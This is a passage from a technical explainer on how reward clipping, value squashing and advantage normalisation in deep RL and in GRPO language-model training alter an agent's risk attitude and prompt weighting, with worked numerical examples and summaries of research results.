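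Tools and users can make the environment random. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that text generation with a tool remains deterministic only if the tool introduces no randomness. A calculator introduces none, but a search engine does if its results change. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), conventional training treats a response as a single action with a certain result, whereas agents that use tools over many steps face uncertain results and see only part of the state.

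Suppose a coding agent can write a simple program that always passes 4 of 10 tests, or one that relies on an online service. The second program passes all 10 tests if the service is available, which happens half the time, and none otherwise. The agent should write the second program if the reward is the number of tests passed, but the simple one if the reward is the square root of that number. If the reward were instead 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, applying an increasing function to it could never change the agent's choice, because only two returns would be possible.

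Random graders have the same effect. If one response gets 10 from half the graders and 0 from the rest, while another gets 4 from all of them, the first has the higher average. Taking the square root of each grade before averaging reverses that order, but taking the square root of each response's average does not.

A training objective can also introduce a risk attitude towards graders without any explicit transformation. Ordinary KL-regularised training depends only on a response's average grade. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives an alternative in which exp(r/β), after a shift that makes the highest possible grade 0, is the probability that a response counts as a success. Averaging this probability over graders gives the response an effective reward of

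β log E[exp(r/β)],

which is never below the average grade. With β = 4, the response that divides the graders has an effective reward of about 7.5, although its average grade is 5. A model trained this way would be risk-seeking and would favour a response with divided grades over one that every grader gave a 7.

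## Clipping, squashing and running normalisation in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks to estimate values or choose actions, often rescale or compress their rewards, value targets or advantages to keep training stable. Some of these transformations also change the agent's risk attitude.

### Clipping rewards

In 2015 Mnih and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned to play many Atari games with the same settings. Rewards differ greatly in size between games, so DQN clipped them to the range −1 to 1.

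Clipping is not a positive affine transformation. In the running example, 4, 7 and 10 all become 1, so the sure 4 is worth 1 and each of the two gambles is worth 0.5. The agent therefore takes the sure 4 instead of gamble A. Clipping can also change choices that involve no chance, because the agent no longer distinguishes a sure 10 from a sure 4. Pohlen and colleagues give the example of a bowling game with a single throw, in which any policy that hits at least one pin becomes optimal.

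Clipping also changes how gains compare with losses. An action that either wins 10 or loses 2 is worth taking when its chance of winning is above 1/6. After clipping, the chance must be above 1/2.

In some games clipping does no harm. Rewards in *Pong* never fall outside the clipping range, and if a game's only nonzero reward is 100, clipping divides it by 100. But van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that clipping generally makes an agent maximise how often it earns rewards instead of their total. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but after clipping DQN receives the same reward for it as for eating a pellet.

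DQN also clipped the error in each update, the gap between the target and the current estimate, to between −1 and 1. This can distort values even when the rewards are unclipped. Without error clipping, the estimate settles at the mean, where the errors average zero. With clipping, it moves towards the median. For a gamble with a 40% chance of 10 and otherwise 0, the estimate settles at about 0.67 instead of 4, because 0.4 × 1 then balances 0.6 × 0.67. If the chance of 10 is 60%, it settles at about 9.33 instead of 6. The agent therefore undervalues gambles that usually lose and overvalues those that usually win. DQN's reward clipping limits this effect because it tends to keep the errors small.

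### Rescaling targets with PopArt

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed an alternative to clipping called PopArt, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the value targets. The network learns a normalised value n(s), and the agent's estimate on the original scale is σn(s) + μ.

Updating μ and σ would change every estimate at once, including correct ones. PopArt therefore adjusts the weights w and the constant b in the network's last layer to cancel the change:

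w_new = (σ/σ_new)w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

For example, suppose μ = 5, σ = 2 and the network's output for some state is 1.5, so the estimate is 2 × 1.5 + 5 = 8. Larger targets then raise μ to 20 and σ to 10. Without the adjustment, the estimate would jump to 35. The adjustment changes the output to −1.2, which keeps the estimate at 10 × (−1.2) + 20 = 8. The network can now learn from a target of 30 as a normalised value of 1.

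PopArt applies a positive affine transformation to the targets, so the network still learns their average and the agent stays risk-neutral. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that PopArt is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on the original targets, except that it divides the updates to the earlier layers by σ², so the scale affects how quickly those layers learn. PopArt also limits the damage from a sudden large target by updating μ and σ before the network learns from it. If the running estimates move 0.01% of the way towards each new target, no normalised target can exceed 100 in absolute value.

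An experiment on 57 Atari games compared PopArt with clipping, using an improved version of DQN. With raw rewards, the typical size of the gradients, which determine how far the network's parameters move, varied by more than six orders of magnitude across 95% of the games, so no single learning rate could suit all of them. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders of magnitude, and PopArt to less than two.

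PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where a random agent scores 0% and a human 100%, the median difference was +0.4% and the mean was +34%. Scores on individual games changed a lot in both directions. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In *Time Pilot*, it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the result partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

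Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single agent on all 57 games at once. They added PopArt to the existing IMPALA agent, with a separate μ and σ for each game. The table shows the median scores, where 100% is human performance.

| Agent | Trained on clipped rewards | Trained on raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
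| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without PopArt, the agent trained on raw rewards learned nothing on at least half the games. Giving IMPALA separate value outputs for each game without rescaling made it slightly worse, so PopArt's improvement came from the rescaling.

As with the two tasks described earlier, rescaling each game separately changes its weight in the total, and games with large returns now get less weight. The mean return, for instance, exceeded 2,500 in *Crazy Climber* but never rose above 15 in *Bowling*. Hessel and colleagues intended this reweighting because they wanted every game to have a similar influence on learning. The agent remains risk-neutral within each game.

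### Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation

Many training programs use a wrapper, a piece of software between the agent and its environment, to rescale rewards. The wrapper keeps a discounted running sum of past rewards and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that sum. According to Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers* documentation, this gives the discounted returns a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Division alone can't make the mean 0, however. The documentation for lagom, a smaller library, explains that its wrapper deliberately doesn't subtract the mean, because that would alter the shape of the rewards. (As with reward centering, subtracting a mean can change the best policy when episodes can end.)

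The libraries differ in whether they also clip the normalised reward. Gymnasium's wrapper has a default discount factor of 0.99 and no setting for clipping. The Stable Baselines3 wrapper normalises rewards by default and has a setting that caps the size of the normalised reward. RL Baselines3 Zoo, a companion collection of training settings, matches that wrapper's discount factor to the agent's and keeps its other defaults.

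Without clipping, the wrapper only multiplies rewards by a positive factor that drifts over time, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as described earlier. The transformation becomes nonlinear only when a reward reaches the clipping limit.

How often this happens depends on how rare the reward is. Suppose the only reward in a task is r, which arrives with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps. The running sum has a standard deviation of

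r√(p(1 − p)/(1 − γ²)),

so the wrapper turns r into

√((1 − γ²)/(p(1 − p))).

The size of the reward r cancels out, so with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 10, the normalised reward reaches the limit if r arrives less often than about once in 5,000 steps, whether r is 1 or 1,000,000. Other independent rewards would increase the standard deviation, so r would have to be rarer still for its normalised value to reach the limit.

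The limit can also reinforce the agent's existing habits. Suppose the agent can choose between gamble A and the sure 4 once every 2,000 steps on average, and earns nothing otherwise. If it usually takes the gamble, the standard deviation is about 1.12. A win is then scaled to 8.9, which is below the limit, so the gamble averages 4.5 while the sure 4 becomes 3.6, and the agent keeps gambling. If it usually takes the sure 4, the standard deviation is only about 0.63. The sure 4 then becomes 6.3, but a win is clipped from 15.8 to 10, so the gamble averages 5 and the agent keeps taking the sure 4. The agent's apparent risk attitude therefore depends on how it behaved earlier in training.

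### Squashing value targets

Several later Atari agents used Pohlen and colleagues' function h, which shrinks large values roughly as a square root does. R2D2 used it with targets that add up the rewards from several steps, and Agent57 used it with a different multi-step target. MuZero, which plans with a learned model of its environment, adopted R2D2's version, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019).

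As shown earlier, h preserves the best policy in deterministic environments but can make an agent undervalue uncertain gains. Multi-step targets reduce this error somewhat, because they add rewards on the original scale before applying h. Two plays of gamble A in a row have a mean total reward of 10. Without discounting, an agent using h values them at about 8.1 with one-step targets, because it adjusts for risk after each gamble, and at about 8.4 with two-step targets.

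Agent57 learns separate values for the game's rewards and for an exploration bonus. Adding these values after squashing them can reverse the order of two actions, even when nothing is random, because the sum of the squashed values isn't an increasing function of the unsquashed total. Suppose the bonus has a weight of 0.3. One action leads to a game reward of 100 and no bonus, for a total of 100. Another leads to a game reward of 90 and a bonus of 20, for a total of 96. With squashed values, the first action scores 10.05 and the second scores 9.44 + 0.3 × 3.78, or 10.57.

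Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues derived a formula that avoids this by undoing h before adding the values and reapplying it afterwards. They found little difference in performance between the two methods and used the simpler sum in their experiments.

MuZero's search also rescales values. It averages the estimated returns from many simulated continuations on the original scale, then subtracts the lowest value found in the search and divides by the range. This is a positive affine transformation, so it preserves the ranking of the averages, but it sets their size relative to the term that encourages the search to try less-visited actions. Averaging on the original scale can't correct a bias already present in the network's value estimates.

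### Where DreamerV3 takes the average

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined experience. They wanted the same settings to work for tasks with very different rewards, so they compressed large numbers with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1).

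Symlog was found to be more effective on average for learning values than an earlier, more complicated transformation. Two versions of DreamerV3 use symlog in ways that look similar but handle randomness differently.

In the first version, from January 2023, the value network assigns probabilities to 255 bins spaced equally from −20 to 20 on the symlog scale. The agent computes a value by averaging the bin positions, weighted by their probabilities, and then undoing symlog. For an even chance of 100 or 0, the squashed outcomes are 4.62 and 0, which average 2.31. Undoing symlog gives about 9, although the mean is 50. The function h gave 31.6 for the same gamble, so symlog introduces a much larger bias. The agent values gamble A at about 2.3, so it prefers the sure 4.

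A later version of the paper replaced this with a method called symexp twohot regression. The bins are at the same places, but the agent converts their positions to the original scale before averaging them. On that scale, the gaps between bins grow with distance from zero. The bins nearest 10, for instance, are at about 9.61 and 11.42. For a sure 10, the network learns to assign a probability of 79% to the lower bin and 21% to the upper one, which gives an average of 10. For gamble A, it assigns 50% to the bin at 0 and splits the rest between the other two in the same proportions, so the average is 5. The uneven spacing affects only how finely the network represents large values, and the agent remains risk-neutral if the probabilities are accurate.

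Even in the first version, the bias affected only part of the agent. To adjust its policy, the agent averaged returns on the original scale over imagined sequences of up to 16 steps. The bias entered those returns through the predicted rewards and values used to compute them.

DreamerV3 also rescales returns before adding an entropy bonus. It tracks the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns and divides returns by this range if it exceeds 1. All returns have the same positive divisor at any given time, so the agent's risk attitude doesn't change. But a larger divisor gives the bonus more weight relative to the returns. If the range is 200, an entropy weight of 0.0003 has the same effect as a weight of 0.06 with unscaled returns.

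The threshold of 1 is meant for tasks with sparse rewards, where returns vary little at first. Dividing by such a small range would magnify noise and make the policy too deterministic to explore. Because of the threshold, doubling every reward can change the policy when the range is below 1, but has no lasting effect when the range is above 1.

### Normalising advantages in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, limits how far each update can change the policy. Implementations commonly split recent experience into minibatches and normalise the advantages in each by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

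Subtracting the mean has little effect on average, because the probabilities of the actions must sum to 1 and cannot all rise together. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies all the advantages in the minibatch by the same positive number. If every minibatch had the same standard deviation, this would only change the size of the update. Even that change may be small with Adam, a common optimiser, because it adjusts each parameter's step to the typical size of its gradient. In *Atari* experiments with a different kind of normalisation, *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that Adam seemed to cancel out many differences in scale.

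The division does matter when the objective includes an entropy bonus. Suppose an agent chooses between gamble A and the sure 4, with an entropy weight of 0.1. Without normalisation, it favours the gamble by odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Normalisation divides the gap of 1 between the means by a standard deviation of about 4.7, which reduces the odds to about 8 to 1. If a sure 5 replaced the gamble, the standard deviation would be close to 0 and the agent would take the 5 almost every time.

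The normalised agent is therefore less likely to choose the gamble than a sure outcome with the same mean. This resembles risk aversion, but with large minibatches the agent still favours the option with the higher mean.

With small minibatches, normalisation can reverse an agent's preference. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 1,000 with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise, so the gamble's mean is 10. Each minibatch contains 32 tries of each option. About 72% of minibatches contain no win, and in these the sure 4 looks better by 4, or 2 standard deviations. In a minibatch with one win, the gamble looks better by about 27, but the win also raises the standard deviation to about 124, so the gap is only 0.22 standard deviations. Averaged over all minibatches, the gap is about 1.4 standard deviations in favour of the sure 4, so the agent learns to avoid the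 gamble.

A rare large loss causes the opposite error. If the rewards in this example were losses instead, the agent would learn to prefer a 1% chance of losing 1,000 to a sure loss of 4. Larger minibatches would weaken this effect by making the standard deviation more stable, as would advantages from other situations in a longer task.

### What game scores reveal about risk attitude

The main argument for these methods is that agents using them perform well. R2D2 and MuZero both squash their value targets, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that they beat the human benchmark on 52 and 51 of the 57 Atari games, respectively. Agent57 beat it on all 57. In the later version of the DreamerV3 paper, Hafner and colleagues tested the agent on 14 tasks with individual techniques removed. Return normalisation and symexp twohot regression both improved average performance, though each technique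 had a large effect on some tasks and little on others.

Average scores suit a designer who wants high average returns. An agent with a distorted objective can earn more than one with the correct objective if the distortion makes learning much easier. But a high score doesn't show that the agent is risk-neutral, and a low score could come from poor learning rather than caution.

A more direct test would offer the agent a choice between a certain reward of 4 and a chance at a reward of 10, and vary the probability of the 10 until the agent was indifferent. The table shows the probability at which this should happen for a single choice if learning is otherwise accurate.

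| Method | Positive affine? | Chance of 10 as good as a sure 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | Yes | 40% |
| PopArt | Yes | 40% |
| Running standard deviation, below the limit | Yes | 40% |
| Advantage normalisation, large minibatches | Yes | 40% |
| DreamerV3, later version | Yes | 40% |
| Raw rewards with clipped errors | No | 50% |
| Value targets squashed with h | No | 53% |
| DreamerV3, first version | No | 67% |
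| Clipped rewards | No | 100% |

Atari games rarely offer such a clear choice, and much of their randomness comes from the test procedure. Hafner and colleagues, for example, used "sticky actions", where the simulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. An agent using h would take a sure 4 points over a 50% chance of 10, lowering its average score by one point. That loss would be easy to miss in a game with scores in the thousands.

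## Normalising rewards within a group of responses

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, to train language models to reason. The model answers each prompt several times, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the group's average. PPO usually trains a second network to estimate how good a typical response is. Using the group's average instead saves memory and computing time.

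### The advantage, step by step

For each prompt, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. Sample G responses from the current model.
2. Score them to get the rewards r₁, …, r_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The result for response i is its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation).

Suppose four responses get rewards of 10, 4, 4 and 0. The mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is about 3.57, so the advantages are 1.54, −0.14, −0.14 and −1.26. The update makes each response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. Doubling all four rewards, or adding 100 to each, would not change the advantages. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

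To see what the division does, suppose first that the algorithm knew the exact mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards for a prompt x under the current policy. The average update would then be

E[((r − μ)/σ) ∇log π(y|x)] = ∇E[r]/σ,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The mean μ drops out because the average of ∇log π is zero. The update therefore points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, and σ only changes its length. A model choosing between gamble A and the sure 4 would learn to take the gamble. No risk attitude enters, and Vojnovic and Yun derive the same limit for very large groups.

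The division matters more if the objective also penalises departures from a reference policy, because it in effect multiplies the penalty weight β by σ, so noisy rewards give the penalty more influence. Vojnovic and Yun show that under GRPO's original penalty, each response's final probability is its reference probability multiplied by an increasing function of its advantage A. For large groups, this function is 1/(1 − A/β). Suppose β = 0.04 and the reference policy is equally likely to choose either of two options. Given a sure 5 and a sure 4, the trained model chooses the 5 about 99.96% of the time. If gamble A, whose mean is also 5, replaces the sure 5, the model still favours the option with the higher mean but chooses it only about 91% of the time.

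### Small groups

In practice, the algorithm estimates the mean and standard deviation from the group itself. With two responses, the mean is halfway between the rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so the higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1. As Vojnovic and Yun point out, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference. A difference of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a difference of 1,000.

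If rewards are random, the model learns to prefer whichever response wins more often. The table compares four gambles with a sure 4.

| Gamble | Mean | Chance of beating the sure 4 | Average advantage against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with probability 0.45, otherwise 0 | 4.5 | 45% | −0.10 |
| 5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 3 | 60% | +0.20 |
| Gamble A | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Gamble B | 3.5 | 50% | 0 |

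The model rejects the first gamble, although its mean is above 4, and accepts the second, although its mean is below 4. It looks risk-averse in one choice and risk-seeking in the other. No utility function can describe its preferences, because they aren't transitive. The model is indifferent between the sure 4 and each of gambles A and B, but it prefers A to B, since A wins half of their pairings and loses only a quarter. (If the scorer always gives the same response the same score, the best response never loses a pairing, so it stays the best choice.)

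Larger groups retain some information about the size of the gaps, but they limit how much one exceptional reward can count. Suppose one response scores R and the other G − 1 score 0. The mean is R/G, and the variance is

[(R − R/G)² + (G − 1)(R/G)²]/G = R²(G − 1)/G².

The standard deviation is therefore R√(G − 1)/G. Dividing the successful response's lead over the mean, R(G − 1)/G, by this gives an advantage of

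√(G − 1).

R cancels out, so rewards of 20 and 2,000 produce the same advantages. In a group of eight, the successful response gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38.

No response in a group of G can have an advantage greater than √(G − 1). The advantages sum to 0 and their squares sum to G. If one advantage is a, the other G − 1 must sum to −a, so their squares sum to at least a²/(G − 1). Then a² + a²/(G − 1) is at most G, so a is at most √(G − 1).

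The limit makes it hard for a model to discover a good gamble. Suppose a model almost always takes the sure 4, but one response in a group of eight tries a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.45. That response's advantage is +2.65 if the gamble wins and −2.65 if it loses, which averages to about −0.26. The model therefore learns to avoid the gamble, and would do so even if the prize were 2,000.

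A model that almost always takes the gamble instead learns to favour the gamble. In a group with one sure reward of 4 and seven gambles, the sure reward has an average advantage of about −0.06, because the seven outcomes show roughly how often the gamble wins and how large its reward is. Training therefore reinforces whichever option the model already prefers. The problem shrinks when each group contains many examples of both options.

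*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) measures a related effect of group size in a trained model. The researchers added a diversity bonus, which made a response's reward depend on the rest of its group, and calculated where the balance between two answers would settle. Dividing by the standard deviation moved this predicted point from 0.875 to 0.686 with four responses per group, and from 0.792 to 0.713 with eight. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with this division reached 0.695 and 0.717 respectively, close to both predictions.

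### When a whole group shares the same luck

In the gambles above, each response's reward depends on a separate random event. When a single event determines the rewards of the whole group, as when every response forecasts the same election, larger groups don't remove the distortion.

Suppose half the group takes gamble A, the other half takes the sure 4, and a single fair coin flip decides the result for every response that gambles. A win gives rewards of 10 and 4, which normalise to +1 and −1. A loss gives 0 and 4, which normalise to −1 and +1. The gamble's average advantage is therefore 0, however large the group. If the gamble won only 45% of the time, the model would learn to avoid it even if the prize were 2,000.

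The earlier exact calculation used a standard deviation that covered all the randomness in the rewards. Here the group's standard deviation depends on how the coin lands, so dividing by it shrinks the gain of 6 and the loss of 4 to the same size. Subtracting the group's mean avoids this problem because it leaves the differences between responses unchanged.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that normalising rewards within a group makes forecasters overconfident. They rewarded a model with the logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened, so a model that maximises expected return should report its true beliefs. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the responses give it 80% and the other half 60%.

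| | Says 80% | Says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the event happens | −0.22 | −0.51 |
| Reward if it doesn't | −1.61 | −0.92 |
| Average reward | −0.639 | −0.632 |
| Average advantage after dividing | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The forecast of 60% earns a slightly higher average reward than the forecast of 80%. After the division, being right counts as much as being wrong, so the forecast of 80% scores much higher. The same process then favours 90% over 80%.

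In a synthetic test, Bereket and Leskovec trained a minimal model on 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. GRPO pushed the forecasts to the lowest or highest value available, 1% or 99%. The average gap between forecast and actual frequency was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls.

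*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, proves that the division leaves the best forecast unchanged if and only if the rewards have the same standard deviation whichever outcome occurs. Otherwise the division can sharpen the forecast into overconfidence, but it can also flatten it or shift probability between outcomes. The project kept the mean subtraction and dropped the division.

### How success is spread over prompts

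Developers often give a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. With only two possible rewards, the division can't create a risk attitude within a prompt. In a group of two responses, its only effect is a constant factor, because the difference between the rewards is always -1, 0 or 1 and so equals its own sign. In larger groups, the division changes how much each prompt counts.

If a response to a prompt is correct with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the average update for a large group is

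∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

Davis and Recht conclude that GRPO approximately maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng derive the same objective in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2026). Rejection sampling, as described at the start, approximately maximises the average of log p. The table shows how the three objectives rank models that answer two equally common prompts.

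| Success rates | Mean | Average of 2 arcsin √p | Average of log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 25% | 0.25 | 1.05 | −1.39 |
| 50% and 2% | 0.26 | 0.93 | −2.30 |
| 75% and 75% | 0.75 | 2.09 | −0.29 |
| 50% and 98% | 0.74 | 2.21 | −0.36 |

In both pairs, the arcsine objective gives the higher score to the model with the lower mean. The arcsine function is concave below a success rate of 50%, where it favours an even spread, and convex above 50%, where it favours an uneven one. The logarithm is concave everywhere, so it gives the even spread the higher score in both pairs.

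This is an attitude to how success is spread over prompts rather than to chance within a prompt, so training this way wouldn't favour a safe line of reasoning over a risky one with the same chance of a correct answer.

The effect is weaker in practice because real groups are small. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for finite groups. With eight responses per prompt, the scores are 0.572 and 0.551 for the first pair and 1.528 and 1.549 for the second, so both reversals remain, but by smaller margins. Developers often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and this also brings the objective closer to the mean.

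Other divisors produce other objectives. The weights below show how much a small increase in p raises each objective, depending on the current success rate.

| Divide by | Objective | Weight at 5% | Weight at 50% | Weight at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Mean | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 21 | 4 | 21 |

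A designer can also choose the objective first. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that any smooth function F(p) can be turned into a training rule by multiplying GRPO's advantages by F′(p)√(p(1 − p)), with p estimated from the group. They also derive the objectives that existing rules imply. For example, some developers multiply GRPO's updates by the failure rate, 1 − p, to concentrate on hard prompts. The implied objective is arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)), which gives weights of about 4.4, 1 and 0.2 at the three success rates in the table.

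Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. All of them have the same optimum if the model is expressive enough, although the choice of function can still affect how training proceeds. Davis and Recht compare this choice to the one between two standard loss functions for classification, which lead to similar classifiers given enough data.

### The dispute over the standard deviation

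In 2025 Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by the standard deviation. They argued that the division gives too much weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model (a difficulty bias). Dr. GRPO also changes how GRPO adjusts for response length, because the original adjustment weakened the penalty for long wrong answers.

When a group splits 7–1, its standard deviation is small, so dividing by it inflates the advantages. The lone response's advantage is 2.65 in size, compared with 1 for every response in an evenly split group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, uses a 7–1 split to explain the bias and concludes that GRPO puts most emphasis on prompts that are almost decided, which is true of the lone response but not of the update as a whole.

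Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if k of G responses are correct, the update equals

[√(k(G − k))/G] × (average direction of correct responses − average direction of wrong ones).

The first factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.5 for a 4–4 split and 0.33 for a 7–1 split. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the factor is squared, which gives 0.25 and 0.11. If the directions differ equally in both groups, the lopsided group has 66% of the even group's influence under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Evenly split groups still have the most influence under GRPO, but by a smaller margin than under Dr. GRPO.

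Small groups also reduce the bias. With very large groups, GRPO weights an improvement at a success rate of 5% about 2.3 times as heavily as one at 50%. With eight responses, the ratio is only about 1.3, largely because most groups at 5% contain no correct response and so provide no learning signal. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. With very large groups, the division raises extreme prompts' share of the learning signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with 6,000 simple prompts, GRPO improved performance on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them, so whether the extra weight is a fault depends on what the developer wants.

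Another objection to dividing by the standard deviation is that it amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. When the responses to a prompt earn nearly equal rewards, dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies differences that may be accidental.

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to set the size of each step. When a prompt's rewards vary a lot, its gradient can change quickly as the model changes, so a large step is risky. The division makes steps smaller for these prompts and larger for prompts whose rewards vary little, because their gradients are more stable.

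They prove that GRPO has a better guaranteed rate of convergence than the same method without the division if the average standard deviation stays below 0.4 (the maximum for right-or-wrong rewards is 0.5). The proof assumes a simplified model, exact gradients, one correct answer per prompt and no interference between prompts. In training, updates for different prompts were nearly independent at first but later began to interfere.

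In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GRPO with the division led GRPO without it by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones after 300 steps, though the lead later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the results with and without the division differed by less than the variation between three training runs. On a harder training set, the division helped the larger model too, but that comparison used only one run.

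This defence is compatible with Liu and colleagues' criticism because it concerns how quickly the model improves on each prompt, and its main proof rules out the conflicts between prompts in which the weighting would affect the final result. Ge and colleagues also describe a variant, IS-GRPO, that keeps the adjusted steps without the bias by picking each prompt with probability proportional to its standard deviation. This cancels the division on average, so the average update again points towards higher mean success. On the 7-billion-parameter model's mostly solved problems, IS-GRPO did better than training without the division, most clearly early on.

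Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, go further than GRPO in favouring hard prompts. Their method, MaxRL, divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With N responses per prompt, it maximises

−[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + … + (1 − p)ᴺ/N],

which approaches log p as N grows. With N = 1, this is p minus a constant, so larger groups change the objective itself as well as reducing noise.

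They compared MaxRL with GRPO in three settings:

- A small network learned to solve mazes, with a million different mazes for training. GRPO with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 16.
- A 360-million-parameter language model trained on GSM8K for 50 passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, overtook GRPO after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.
- Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 maths problems, with 16 responses to each. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's success rate on a single attempt.

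MaxRL's advantage was larger when the models could make many attempts and a perfect checker picked out any correct answer. In that setting, models trained with GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as those trained with MaxRL to reach the same success rate. This fits the logarithm's emphasis on prompts the model rarely solves, since a small chance of success on each attempt adds up over many attempts.

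Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, found smaller differences. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps, with eight responses per problem, and ran each of four variants twice, including Dr. GRPO and MaxRL's rule. The variants' average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while two runs of the same variant differed by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for a single run of standard GRPO. Hou describes the differences as within the noise between runs, but the 4-point range across variants is more than twice the largest gap between repeated runs. Two short runs per variant are too few to show whether the variants differ in accuracy.

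The prompt format had a much larger effect in Hou's study. Without examples in the prompt, the untrained model answered 0.08% of problems correctly, so almost every group contained only wrong answers. Adding three examples raised its accuracy to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups then provided a learning signal.

The task may also explain some of the disagreement. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to express its uncertainty accurately, and found that dropping the division raised its score by an average of 0.06. The maths experiments used fixed right-or-wrong rewards, for which the division only reweights prompts. In forecasting, where outcomes are random, the division can change the best response to a single prompt.

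### Mistakes by the grader

Hou also tested a grader that reverses its verdict with probability ε. If a response is correct with probability p, its expected reward becomes

(1 − 2ε)p + ε,

which is a positive affine transformation of p when ε is below 0.5. The best response to each prompt therefore stays the best. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that a perfect grader produced.

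Grading mistakes at a rate of ε multiply the difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong responses by 1 − 2ε. GRPO doesn't cancel this factor exactly, because the mistakes don't shrink the standard deviation in proportion. Hou argues that it does, since the advantage doesn't change when all rewards shrink together, but the individual rewards are still 0 or 1. At a success rate of 50%, the standard deviation stays at 0.5, so mistakes of 10% reduce the large-group update by 20%. At a success rate of 5%, the standard deviation rises from 0.22 to 0.35, which reduces the update by about half. Noisy grading therefore weakens GRPO's emphasis on very hard prompts. The Adam optimiser can compensate for a reduction that affects all prompts equally, but not for this difference between them.

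### Scaling by batch and combining several rewards

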